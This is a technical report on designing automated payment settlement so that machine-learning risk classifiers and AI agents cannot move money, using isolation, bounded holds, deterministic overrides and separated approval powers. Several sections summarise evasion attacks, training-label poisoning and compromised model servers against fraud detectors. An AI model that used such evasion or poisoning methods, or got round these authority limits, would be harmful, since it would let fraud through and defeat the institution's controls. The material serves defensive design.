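# Limiting what a machine-learning risk classifier can do in automated financial settlement

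## What automated settlement is and where the risk classifier sits

Automated settlement is the transfer of money or securities between accounts by computer systems that check and carry out each instruction without a person approving it. Settlement discharges an obligation. For example, if a tenant owes her landlord €500, the debt ends when a ledger moves €500 to the landlord's account. Many institutions that run such systems also use a risk classifier, a model trained on past transactions that scores each new one for fraud, anomaly or likely failure to settle. These scores are estimates, and on a large volume of payments some will be wrong every day. The design problem is to use the scores while leaving the power to move money with components whose behaviour engineers can state in advance.

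### The path of one payment

Suppose the tenant tells her bank to send the €500 to her landlord, who banks elsewhere. Her bank receives a payment order, a message that names the payer, the payee, their accounts and the amount. The bank first validates the order through a series of yes-or-no checks. It authenticates the tenant, then confirms that the message is complete and unaltered and that her account holds enough money.

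Next the bank computes values that describe the payment, such as whether she has paid this account before and how €500 compares with her usual transfers. It passes them to the classifier, which returns a score. The score goes to the settlement gate, which runs fixed rules and is the only component that can instruct the ledger to transfer money. The gate gives one of three verdicts, in rising order of strictness: release (settle the payment), hold (delay it for a check) or refuse (reject it). Not every institution has a separate gate, and in some products a high score blocks the payment directly.

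If the gate releases the payment, the tenant's bank debits her account and sends a transfer order into a payment system, the shared arrangement banks use to pay each other. The system debits her bank and credits the landlord's bank on its ledger, and the landlord's bank credits the landlord. All of this happens by book entry, without any object changing hands. The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998) uses the phrase "book entry" in its definition of a transfer order.

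Finality is the point after which a settled transfer can no longer be revoked under the system's rules. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central-bank committee now called the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, and as "a legally defined moment". Under Article 5 of the directive, neither a participant nor anyone else may revoke a transfer order from the moment set by the system's rules. Those rules can place that moment before the balances change. A designer therefore has to find that moment in the rulebook and run the classifier before it, because a later score can only start an investigation.

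Clearing comes before settlement. In the CPMI definition, it covers transmitting and reconciling transactions, in some cases confirming them, and possibly netting them, which means offsetting what the parties owe each other. If the tenant's bank has €3.0 million of payments to make to the landlord's bank and €2.8 million to receive from it, a deferred net settlement system moves only the €0.2 million difference at the end of the cycle. A real-time gross settlement system moves each payment separately, in full, as it arrives.

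This difference affects where to place a risk check. In a net system, the tenant's €500 becomes part of a total, and removing it would change what the two banks owe each other. The directive's recitals (the explanatory clauses before its articles) leave systems free to test orders before netting. Once netting has taken place, the directive does not allow a claim arising from fraud or technical error to unwind it.

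### Why a mistaken release is harder to undo than a mistaken hold

If the gate holds an honest payment by mistake, the tenant's money is still in her bank, and staff can release it once they find nothing wrong. But if it releases a fraudulent payment, the bank cannot simply reverse the entry once the transfer is final. The directive's recitals preserve any right to recovery or restitution in cases of fraud, provided that the transfer order itself stands. The victim therefore has a claim against whoever received the money, but has to find that person while they still have it.

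Criminals try to make stolen money hard to recover by moving it quickly. They do this through instant payments and organised networks of money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen funds, according to Giorgio Andreoli, head of the European Payments Council, an industry body, in The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026). In The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026), a deputy governor of the Central Bank of Ireland urged people to report scams as soon as possible because early reports raise the chance of getting money back.

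Most money lost to fraudulent credit transfers (payments that the payer's bank pushes to the payee's bank) seems not to be recovered. Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA* puts the value of these frauds in the European Economic Area at €2.5 billion in 2024. The ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank, put losses on credit transfers that year at €2.2 billion, of which customers bore about 85%. The two totals may not cover exactly the same payments, since a bank can book a loss some time after the fraud, but the gap between them is too small to suggest large recoveries.

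A mistaken hold still does harm. It can make rent late or a house purchase fall through, and releasing the money a week later repairs neither. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) require central counterparties to settle accepted obligations with finality on the intended date. The law also limits how long a bank may delay a customer's payment. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to prefer a short hold to a release when the evidence is bad, but not when holds become long or numerous.

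### From features to a verdict

A feature is one input value to the classifier. Adyen, a payments company that screens card transactions for merchants, lists several in its documentation, *Machine learning rules*: the number of days since an email address first appeared in its data, the fraud rate of transactions from the same internet address, the time the shopper spent typing the card number, and whether the email address contains the shopper's name. None of these proves fraud alone, so the classifier combines them.

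Logistic regression is the simplest common way of doing so. The model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training sets the weights so that past frauds tend to score high and past honest payments low. In an invented model with b = −7, a payment with nothing odd about it scores about 0.001. A first payment to a new payee adds 2 to the sum, and an amount far above what the customer usually pays adds 1.5, so a payment with both features has a sum of −3.5 and scores about 0.03. Gradient boosting, which many recent systems use, replaces the weighted sum with a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses, but it is harder for people to interpret.

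Some models need no examples of fraud. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) includes an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each transaction into eight numbers and then tries to rebuild the transaction from them. The network trains only on transactions without laundering, so it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

The system usually flags a payment when its score s is at or above a chosen threshold t and lets it pass otherwise. A false positive is an honest payment that is flagged, and a false negative is a fraudulent payment that passes. The same terms apply when the model predicts outages or settlement failures. Lowering t catches more fraud but flags more honest customers, and raising t does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model or better features.

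Where to put t depends on what the two errors cost. Let L be the cost of missing a fraud and H the cost of holding an honest payment, and suppose that s is the true probability of fraud. Letting the payment pass costs s·L on average, and holding it costs (1 − s)·H. Holding is the cheaper choice when

s > H / (H + L)

If a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a needless hold, the threshold for holding a payment is a 1% chance of fraud. The system therefore holds the hypothetical payment with a score of 0.03, although it is about 97% likely to be legitimate. A classifier can be worth using even if most of the payments it flags are legitimate.

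Adyen's advice to merchants follows the same reasoning. Its model assigns each transaction a risk level from Very Low to Very High, and the merchant chooses the level at which blocking starts. Adyen recommends a Low or Medium threshold for retailers with thin margins and high fraud costs. It recommends a High or Very High threshold for sellers of digital goods, because each fraud costs them little, while declining an honest sale may drive a customer away.

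The formula holds only for a calibrated score, meaning that about 3% of payments scored 0.03 are fraudulent. Many scores are not calibrated. Developers often give the rare fraud cases extra weight in training, as *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* does with its supervised models, and this usually pushes scores above the true frequencies. An autoencoder's error is not a probability at all. In such cases developers can set the threshold by rank. The Rwandan autoencoder's cut-off is the 99.5th percentile of errors on a validation sample, so one transaction in 200 in that sample exceeds it. This kind of threshold fixes how many transactions analysts review, but not how many of those involve laundering.

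### What institutions use classifiers for

Detecting card fraud is the most familiar use, and Adyen's documentation describes a commercial service in operation. Its fraud model can block a payment before the request goes to the card issuer for authorisation, unless the payment has triggered one of the merchant's "allow" rules. Adyen warns that the model cannot detect all fraud and recommends adding custom rules, but the documentation gives no error rates. With bank and mobile-money transfers, the model's output more often goes to a person. In the Rwandan design, for example, thresholds sort the scores into bands for analysts to review.

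In high-value payment systems, which banks use for large and urgent transfers between themselves, known anomalies are so rare that a model has almost no examples to learn from. Desai, Kosse and Sharples (2024), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, worked around this with data from Canada's system, which then settled about 35,000 transactions a day worth some 135 billion Canadian dollars, an average of nearly 4 million each. They trained a gradient-boosting model to predict whether a bank had submitted a given payment in the morning or the afternoon, since the correct answer is always known. A payment the model gets wrong is unusual in some way, and only those payments go on to a second model, an isolation forest. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives the highest scores to the points that end up alone after few splits.

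On normal days the first model guessed correctly for 97.6% of payments. The researchers then altered real payments, raising the amount or shifting the time, and the model caught 92.2% of the fakes, against 66.4% for logistic regression. The second model gave the altered payments scores about twice as high, on average, as the originals. Because these tests used payments that had already settled and anomalies the researchers made themselves, they show that the method can pick out odd payments, but not how many real attacks it would stop. The share of wrong guesses rose to 46% during the Covid-19 period, when the banks changed their habits for honest reasons. Desai and colleagues take this as proof that the model notices departures from usual behaviour, but a gate that acted on the output would have produced many false positives.

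Other models monitor the system instead of individual payments. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (2025) builds features from the messages that pass through TIPS, the Eurosystem's service for settling instant payments, and looks for longer processing times or a drop in settled volume. According to the paper, the method was effective on both real incidents and controlled simulations. Its alarms concern outages, so the natural response is to call an engineer.

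In securities markets, the common worry is a settlement fail, a trade that does not settle on the agreed date because, for example, the seller cannot deliver the shares in time. The custodian bank BNY Mellon built a model to predict these fails. PostTrade 360°, a securities industry outlet, reported from its Helsinki conference that the service helps clients avoid about 40 to 50% of them. That figure came from the bank's own digital business leader, without an explanation of how it was measured. Some large clients were paying 10 to 20 million dollars a year for fails. The model's warnings are useful because someone can act on them before the settlement date, and the model needs no power over the ledger to give them.

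### A worked example

The rest of this report uses an invented institution as its running example. It settles 100,000 non-instant transfers a day, averaging €500, for a total of €50 million. Its fixed rules catch some frauds, but another 50 a day get past them, averaging €2,000, for a total of €100,000. The classifier flags 60% of these remaining frauds and 0.2% of legitimate payments.

| Payments per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
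|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest | about 200 | about 99,750 | 99,950 |
| Total | about 230 | about 99,770 | 100,000 |

About 13% of the flags are right (30 out of 230). The false-positive rate of 0.2% sounds tiny, but it applies to a group some 2,000 times larger than the frauds. In general, if π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the share of frauds that the classifier flags and f the share of honest payments that it flags, the fraction of correct flags is

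πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π = 0.0005, r = 0.6 and f = 0.002, which gives 0.13. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure for this institution, because the classifier classifies 99.78% of payments correctly, while a rule that released every payment would be right for 99.95% of them and stop no fraud. If the frauds the classifier misses are of average size, criminals still receive €40,000 a day, and the classifier flags about €60,000 of fraud and €100,000 of honest payments.

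Some of these numbers are realistic. The average fraudulent credit transfer in the euro area was €1,800 in the second half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), and in Belgium it was €2,392 in all of 2025, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). The average transfer of €500 used here is low compared with the euro-area average of €6,100 reported by Cyprus Mail.

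The invented figures keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but they assume far too much fraud, which makes the classifier look better than it would at a realistic rate. Fraud makes up 0.2% of the value that the institution settles, a hundred times the rate of about 0.002% in the ECB figures for all payments in the European Economic Area. At that lower rate, the institution would see one €2,000 fraud every two days. With the same error rates, the classifier would still raise about 200 false flags a day, and only about one flag in 670 would be correct.

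Three controls let the institution use the model's flags without giving the model control of the money. The first is isolation: the model runs apart from the payment system and exchanges data with it only through a feature interface, which fixes the list of input values the model receives and the form of the answer it returns. The second is bounded actions: the model's answer can trigger only actions that the institution has limited in advance in kind, value, number and duration, whatever the score. The third is the deterministic override, a fixed rule that overrides the model's answer and always gives the same result for the same inputs. These controls restrict the model's action authority but do not correct wrong scores. Action authority is the set of changes to a payment or an account that a component can cause without anyone else's approval.

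## List the failures the design must contain

A wrong score does damage only when it affects a payment or an account, so a designer can sort failures by the harm they cause. The system may release payments it should have stopped, such as the 20 frauds a day that the classifier in the running example misses. It may stop honest payments, such as the about 200 a day that the classifier flags by mistake. Or a component that should have no access to the ledger may alter it. Ledger tampering has no normal daily rate, and the amount moved does not depend on what customers send, because a component that can write to the ledger can move any balance it can reach.

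Isolation guards against ledger tampering because an isolated model cannot send a transfer instruction, even if an attacker takes over the machine it runs on. Bounded actions limit how many honest payments the model can stop, mainly through a hold budget. This budget caps the number and total value of payments that the model can cause the gate to hold in a given period. Once it is used up, further high scores cause no holds. A deterministic override limits wrongful releases, but only of payments that a fixed rule recognises. For example, a rule that refuses every transfer to a list of known mule accounts still blocks such a transfer when the model gives it a score of 0.001.

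None of these controls finds a fraud that both the rules and the model have missed. The 20 missed frauds reach the gate with valid credentials, enough money in the account and a low score, and they match no rule, so the gate releases them. An institution still loses €40,000 a day to these frauds even when all its controls work perfectly.

### The failure table

| Cause | Effect on the score | Effect on payments | Control that limits it |
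|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Some honest payments score high and some frauds low | The gate holds honest payments and releases frauds every day | Bounded actions limit the holds; nothing limits the missed frauds |
| Drift, as fraudsters or honest customers change their habits | Scores lose accuracy, slowly or overnight | More frauds pass, or mistaken holds multiply | Bounded actions limit the holds; a new fixed rule can catch a new fraud pattern once staff know of it |
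| Inputs shaped by fraudsters | Chosen frauds score low | The gate releases them | Deterministic override, if a fixed rule matches the payment |
| Poisoned training labels | The next model scores some frauds low, and perhaps some honest payments high | Errors in both directions until staff clean the data and retrain | Bounded actions for holds; deterministic override where a rule matches |
| Faulty model update | Scores shift at once, for everyone or for one group of customers | A wave of holds or of releases | Bounded actions for holds; rules-only operation once staff notice |
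| Compromised model server | The attacker chooses the scores | Accomplices' payments pass and other people's stop; without isolation, the attacker may also reach the ledger | Isolation for the ledger; bounded actions for holds; deterministic override where a rule matches |
| One vendor's model failing at many institutions | Scores go wrong everywhere at the same time | Holds or releases across the market | Each institution's hold budget limits its own holds; nothing limits the total |

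In rules-only operation, the gate ignores the model and decides by fixed rules. This ends the mistaken holds, but in the running example it also releases the 30 frauds a day, worth €60,000, that the model would have flagged. Faults in the software that computes the features have much the same effects as a faulty update. The fixed rules can also contain errors.

Drift that causes missed fraud is hard to see in the daily figures. Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the classifier's detection rate drops from 60% to 40%. The institution now releases 30 frauds a day instead of 20, but the number of flags falls only from about 230 to about 220, which looks like an ordinary quiet day. Drift in honest customers' behavior is easier to notice. During the Covid-19 period, for example, the Canadian payment-timing model would have used up any modest hold budget early in the day.

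A faulty software release can cause heavy losses within minutes, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, but a faulty model update can also go unnoticed for months. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud model that began to rely on a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, after retraining. Engineers reset the threshold so that the model still declined 12.5% of transactions. Among legitimate customers, the rate of mistaken declines rose from 11% to 25% in the disfavoured group and fell to 5% in the other. Alarms on the overall decline rate and on fraud losses never went off in the 200 batches after the change. An alarm on how far wrong decisions lay from the decision boundary went off after 13 batches, but it relies on confirmation of which payments were fraudulent, which arrives weeks later.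 A hold budget would not have helped either, because the total number of declines stayed the same.

An attacker who takes over the model server can make the classifier fail in whichever direction benefits them. Giving every payment a low score has the same effect as switching the classifier off, which costs €60,000 a day, and more once accomplices increase their efforts. If the gate acted on scores without a hold budget, the attacker could also stop all 100,000 transfers, worth €50 million, by giving every payment a high score.

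### Inputs shaped by fraudsters

A fraudster chooses some of the values the classifier receives, such as a payment's amount and time, but cannot edit the bank's record of when the account was opened. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change a model's answer, and a robust model is one that resists such inputs. The experiments on financial classifiers differ mainly in how much they let the attacker alter.

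The most careful comparison is *FraudBench*, a preprint by Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026). It covers four public datasets: European card payments with anonymised features, online card payments, loans from the US platform Lending Club, and simulated card payments. Zeng and colleagues trained a small neural network on a sample of each, then moved each numerical feature in the test records by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. They ran this attack once with no further limits and once with two more. In the second run, every altered record had to remain valid, so a loan's instalment still had to match its amount, interest rate and term. The attacker could also change only fields that a real attacker might control. For example, a borrower could misstate income or the purpose of the loan, but could not change credit-bureau records.

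The results are PR-AUC scores. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots the fraction of flags that are correct against the fraction of frauds caught as the flagging threshold changes. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data. The last column gives the score under attack for a network that was also trained on altered records, a defence called adversarial training.

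| Dataset | Share of frauds or defaults | No attack | Attack without limits | Attack with realistic limits | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | not tested | 0.580 (without limits) |
| Online payments | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 (realistic limits) |
| Loan defaults | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 (realistic limits) |
| Simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 (realistic limits) |

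Without limits on the attacker, the attack makes the network almost useless on three of the four datasets. With realistic limits, the network for online payments loses very little performance, because the attacker cannot change most of its useful features. The loan model does no better with the limits than without them. Its score of 0.105 is well below the 0.20 of a random ranking and close to the lowest possible at that default rate, so the attack has nearly reversed the order of good and bad loans. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how many of the features the model relies on can be changed by an attacker. This is a reason to build features from the institution's own records where possible, although someone who controls an account adds to its history with every payment.

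Their results also show that a badly exposed model can look safe if the test filters out invalid records only after the attack. On the loan data, they first ran the attack without enforcing any rules and then discarded every altered record that broke one. On average, this left fewer than four valid records with a changed prediction, from a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. When the attack followed the rules from the start, it produced more than 2,800 such records.

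The tests leave two gaps that matter for payments. The permitted changes were too small to turn one category into another, so the tests provide little evidence about a fraudster who switches to a different type of merchant. Zeng and colleagues also report no realistically limited attack on gradient-boosted trees alone. An attack without limits cut the trees' score on online payments to 0.037, but only about 3% of the altered records were valid, so the figure is a poor measure of real exposure.

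*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested a neural network on credit-default data against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The attacker could alter fields such as repayment amounts or self-reported income, but not a date of birth or the age of an account. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.3%. AUROC, the probability that a random defaulter scores higher than a random good borrower, fell from 0.735 to 0.658. Expected loss on the loan portfolio, calculated by multiplying each loan's predicted chance of default by the amount at stake, rose by about 5%. The attack changes predictions but not what borrowers do, so the 5% is a change in forecast losses, not money that a lender lost.

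The few tests on fraud detectors come closer to the settlement problem. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review, noted that little work existed on attacks against such systems, and that one of the datasets in use was much smaller than most bank data and had a larger share of positive cases. In *FRAUDability* (2023), an attack that chose sequences of transactions to maximise profit took €2,747 in a test, against €215 and €244 for two simpler strategies. Keeping the model secret seems to be a weak defence. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that attacks on card-fraud models remained effective without access to the model. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) found that extra knowledge did not significantly raise an attacker's success rate until the attacker knew everything. Someone who has copied the model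 from a compromised server may well know everything, so the break-in can keep causing losses after engineers have cleaned the server.

### Poisoned training labels

Poisoning means corrupting a classifier's training examples, or the labels that mark them as fraudulent or honest, so that the next version of the model misclassifies payments. Unlike a manipulated input, poisoning leaves an error in the model that also affects later payments.

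In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut a model's catch rate (the share of fraudulent insurance claims it caught) from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, attributes the fall to flipping 5% of the labels. The same proportional drop would cut the catch rate of the classifier in the running example from 60% to about 32%, and raise the fraud it misses from €40,000 to about €68,000 a day. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The accuracy, catch rate and F1 score (which combines the catch rate with the fraction of flags that are correct) imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it. A fall in performance is believable, but its size is uncertain.

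Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested poisoning on two real bank datasets in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* and found that it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the detector. In the best case, their countermeasure, a form of adversarial training, reduced the amount of money stolen by 100%.

An attacker can poison a fraud model without breaking into a database. In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Biarese points out that if a bank retrains its detector periodically, the frauds that got past the old version enter the new training data, labelled "honest" until a victim complains. The next model therefore learns to miss the same kind of fraud. The hold budget does not affect this process, and a fixed rule helps only if staff discover the pattern and write one.

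### One vendor's model at many institutions

Many institutions buy fraud scores from the same few vendors or pool their data in consortia, which circulate lists of suspect accounts and devices. Sharing helps each institution detect fraud it has not yet seen, but an error in the shared data or model reaches all of them at once.

Suppose ten institutions like the one in the example use the same vendor, and a faulty update raises the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 1%. Together they flag about 10,000 honest payments a day. If each had its own model and only one were faulty, the total would be about 2,800. A customer whose payment fails at one bank could then try another, but with a shared model the second bank may well stop it too. If all ten switch to rules-only operation, they release 300 fraudulent payments a day, worth €600,000, that a working model would have flagged.

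Aldridge and Krawciw describe the mechanism with a simple equation. The decision error of institution i in a given period is

dᵢ = μ + βF + √(1 − β²)·εᵢ

where μ is the average error, F is the shared signal, εᵢ is the institution's own random error, and β measures how heavily it relies on the shared signal. F and εᵢ are independent and have the same spread, so if two institutions have the same β, the correlation between their errors is β². At β = 0.9 it is 0.81. No institution can work out this correlation from its own records, because it depends on what the others use.

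Aldridge and Krawciw expect β to be high for fraud models because institutions join consortia to rely on shared data, the market for fraud scores is concentrated, and a large data breach or fraud campaign affects the shared data for every member at once. They give plausible reasons but no measurements from payment firms. In their simulation of two trading agents, the chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. They chose the parameters to produce those figures and assumed that each agent alone loses money 60% of the time in calm markets and 85% under stress. Two independent agents with those odds would both lose money 36% and 72% of the time, so the shared signal explains little of the rise.

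Aldridge and Krawciw also warn that a vendor can update a model without telling its clients. They propose that institutions log the vendor's model version with every score and disclose which consortia and vendors they depend on. The log would help staff trace a sudden change to its cause. Disclosure would let a supervisor see the concentration, which no hold budget at a single bank can reduce.

### Whether system design can replace a robust model

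*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most organisations should change the system around a model before they try to make the model robust. According to the paper, robust models take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate. Attacks on models are rare in practice, since criminals tend to have easier methods. Only one of the eight cases examined in the paper involved a known theft of money. In that case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

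They support the argument with a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up on all inputs. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust model breaks even when

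z = pA

If a classifier is 95% accurate without a defence and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the defended version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Attacks are usually far rarer than 1%, so the defence can usually lower accuracy by much less than one percentage point.

For payments, the assumption of equal costs is wrong, as Raff and colleagues themselves recognise for a lender whose money a criminal has moved abroad. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation gives

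z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

In the running example, A is 0.9978, and p is 0.0005 if all 50 daily frauds are attacks. With equal costs, the institution could accept about 50 extra errors a day in exchange for robustness. If a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a needless hold, as in the earlier threshold example, it could accept about 4,700. That is an upper limit, because the ordinary classifier still catches 60% of the frauds and no known training method stops every attack. More realistically, each additional fraud caught is worth up to 99 additional needless holds.

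The claimed loss of accuracy is also doubtful for models of this kind. On the loan data, the adversarially trained network of Zeng and colleagues scored slightly higher under attack (0.316) than the ordinary network did without one (0.308). Baviskar found that adversarial training raised AUROC from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack. The protection was modest, since AUROC under attack rose only from 0.658 to 0.666. Both studies used small networks, which take little compute to train. The other defences that Zeng and colleagues tried were worse. Clipping extreme input values gave no reliable benefit, and an average of three different models scored only 0.030 under attack on online payments. Adversarial training is therefore worth trying for a payment classifier, but a designer cannot assume that it will withstand an attack.

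Raff and colleagues' alternatives work when something other than the model can expose the fraud. The tax office could have made deepfaked faces useless by requiring businesses to register in person and issuing each one a cryptographic key. In a payment system, the equivalent measures are strong customer authentication and fixed rules against known mule accounts. They stop a thief who has stolen a password, regardless of how the classifier scores the payment.

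The other checks do not stop a payment that the real customer makes because a criminal has deceived her. She passes authentication, her account holds the money, and the payee's account is not yet on any list. The only warning may be a set of weak signs, such as a new payee, an unusual amount and an odd hour, which only the classifier weighs together. If the criminal can keep the score low, no other check will stop the payment. Raff and colleagues accept this for a comparable case, an antivirus product that attackers learned to fool, and call robust methods one of the only viable options there. They also say robustness should be a primary concern for organisations such as banks and financial institutions, because the rewards attract constant attacks.

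Two of their other recommendations are much less effective for payments. One is to have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. In the running example, only about one released payment in 5,000 is a missed fraud, so staff who check 1,000 a day would see one roughly every five days, and they might not recognise it. The other is to sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. But if nobody has reported a fraud yet, its label is already wrong when it is signed.

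System design can limit the loss even from frauds that only the classifier can detect. For instance, a fixed daily limit on transfers to new payees applies whatever score the classifier gives a payment. If that limit were €1,000, a deceived customer could lose no more than that on the first day, which may give her or her bank time to notice the fraud.

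## Decide which actions a risk score may trigger

A daily limit on transfers to new payees works because the score cannot change it. The designer has to decide whether a score may trigger each of the payment system's other actions. That decision depends mainly on how much staff can undo if the score is wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents in finance into twelve classes, graded by reversibility and consequence. The scale runs from reading data (A1) to creating further agents and giving them credentials (A12). Recommendations (A4) are fully reversible, payment holds and card blocks (A8) are partly reversible, and movements of funds (A9) are irreversible. The scale is a proposal in a working draft. It does not name every action a payment system can take, so some placements in this table are a matter of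 judgement.

| Action | Nearest class | What it takes to undo | May a score trigger it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the score | A5, internal record | Correct the record | Yes |
| Alert an analyst | A4, recommend or route | Close the alert | Yes |
| Ask the customer for further authentication | A7, external message, with a short hold | The customer answers; nobody can recall the message | Yes, within caps |
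| Hold one payment | A8, bounded transaction | Staff end the hold, but a missed deadline stays missed | Yes, within caps |
| Refuse one payment | A8 | The customer has to send a new order | No |
| Freeze an account | A8, or A11 (changes to access) | Staff unfreeze it, but payments due in the meantime have failed | No |
| Release a payment | A9, movement of funds | Nothing reliable once the transfer is final | No |

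The classifier only computes a score, which belongs to class A2, but the code that acts on the score can give it more power. If that code refuses every payment that scores above 0.9, the classifier can in effect refuse payments, even if its designers meant it only to advise. A low score does not cause a release if the fixed rules would have let the payment through anyway.

A hold and a freeze both fit class A8, so reversibility alone does not distinguish them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds two measures: how many steps an agent takes between human checks, and how much it can affect when it fails. A mistaken hold delays one payment. If the roughly 200 false flags a day in the running example froze accounts instead, up to 200 honest customers a day would be unable to pay for anything.

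The same work argues that detection and reversal are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution is willing to accept. The designer must then withhold the permission or send the action through a separate path with its own authorisation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns automated software security, gives a similar rule for decisions too fast for a person to approve one by one. An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance, and each action in it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A two-hour hold qualifies if the payment is due tomorrow, but not if it is for a house purchase with a deadline in an hour.

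Hsu and colleagues ask institutions to list the permitted and prohibited classes of action, so that a tester can compare the lists with the credentials a system holds. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) adds a middle category of actions that need escalation to someone with more authority. In the running example, the institution's model could log, alert, ask for authentication and hold on its own. It could propose a refusal or a freeze to staff, but no score could cause a release.

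### Grant recommending, approving and transmitting separately

Recommending means proposing a verdict, approving means committing the institution to the payment, and transmitting means sending the instruction that moves the money. In the running example, the classifier recommends, the gate's fixed rules approve, and only the gate has the credential to transmit. Staff can cancel a hold that the classifier caused, but they don't have a credential for the ledger either.

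Approval needs its own check because the facts can change after an assessment. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, describe a bank with a payment cap of 100 units, of which it has used 20. A payment of 60 units passes its assessment at time 0, and the bank commits to it at time 10. In between, the customer may withdraw the authority to pay, or a second payment of 60 units may arrive. Each payment fits within the remaining 80 units, but together they total 120.

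Their contract therefore treats a favourable assessment as a proposal. At commitment, the bank rechecks authority and the cap and books the payment in one indivisible step, so no other payment can take the capacity in between. Kurz and colleagues prove that this preserves the cap and that withdrawing authority stops any payment the bank has not yet committed. The proof assumes that every payment passes through this step and that the bank processes commitments and withdrawals in one agreed order. Kurz and colleagues also ran constructed sequences of events. A version that relied on the earlier assessment released the payment in 23 of the 123 sequences where it should have stayed on hold. They chose the sequences to cover the possible orderings, so this is not an error rate for any real bank.

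Transmission needs separate treatment because a message can go missing after the bank has committed to a payment. If the sending component treated each retry as a new payment, the bank could pay twice. Kurz and colleagues give each request an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the request counts only once. They keep the amount reserved until reconciliation shows whether the first instruction arrived. A hold that reaches its deadline goes to someone more senior instead of being released automatically.

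Formally separating these powers does not prevent components from combining them. Hsu and colleagues point out that several agents can together perform an action that none of them may perform alone. For example, one retrieves data, another builds a transaction, and a third submits it. Similarly, in a payment system, a score could start a script that marks payments as approved, and another service could then send every payment marked that way. A designer can look for such chains by tracing every path from the score to the credential used to move money.

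Human approval can also be a formality. An analyst who clears all 230 daily flags in under an hour spends about 15 seconds on each, and most outcomes then follow the model's recommendation. Hsu and colleagues would classify such a system by how it works in practice, as one without real approval of each action. They suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether anyone catches them.

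Even with these powers separated, the designer may ignore a recommendation, let it make the approval verdict stricter, or let it also relax some checks.

### Keep the model off the authorisation path

FST Pay, a design for teenagers' payments in India, gives a model no part in the decision. Burhan, Quadri and Sultana (2026), in *FST Pay*, specify six fixed checks that sort each payment into ALLOW, REVIEW or BLOCK:

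| Check | If the payment fails it |
|---|---|
| The amount is within the limit for a single payment | BLOCK |
| The merchant's category is not prohibited, as gambling is | BLOCK |
| The time is within permitted hours | BLOCK |
| The phone passes a hardware integrity test | BLOCK |
| Total spending over a recent period is within its limit | REVIEW |
| The payee is on an approved list and the amount is below the guardian's threshold | REVIEW |

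The BLOCK checks take precedence, and only a payment that passes all six gets ALLOW. Suppose the single-payment limit is 5,000 rupees and the guardian's threshold is 1,000. A payment of 300 rupees to an approved shop goes through if the other checks pass. A payment of 2,000 waits for the guardian to approve it on a phone, and the system blocks a payment of 6,000.

A language model enters only after settlement, when it reads the record of the decision and writes an explanation for the family. Its credentials let it read events but not write to the ledger or the wallet, or change an authorisation. In the paper's notation, with Cap(f) for the set of things a component f can do,

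Cap(AI) ∩ {write-ledger, write-wallet, mutate-auth} = ∅

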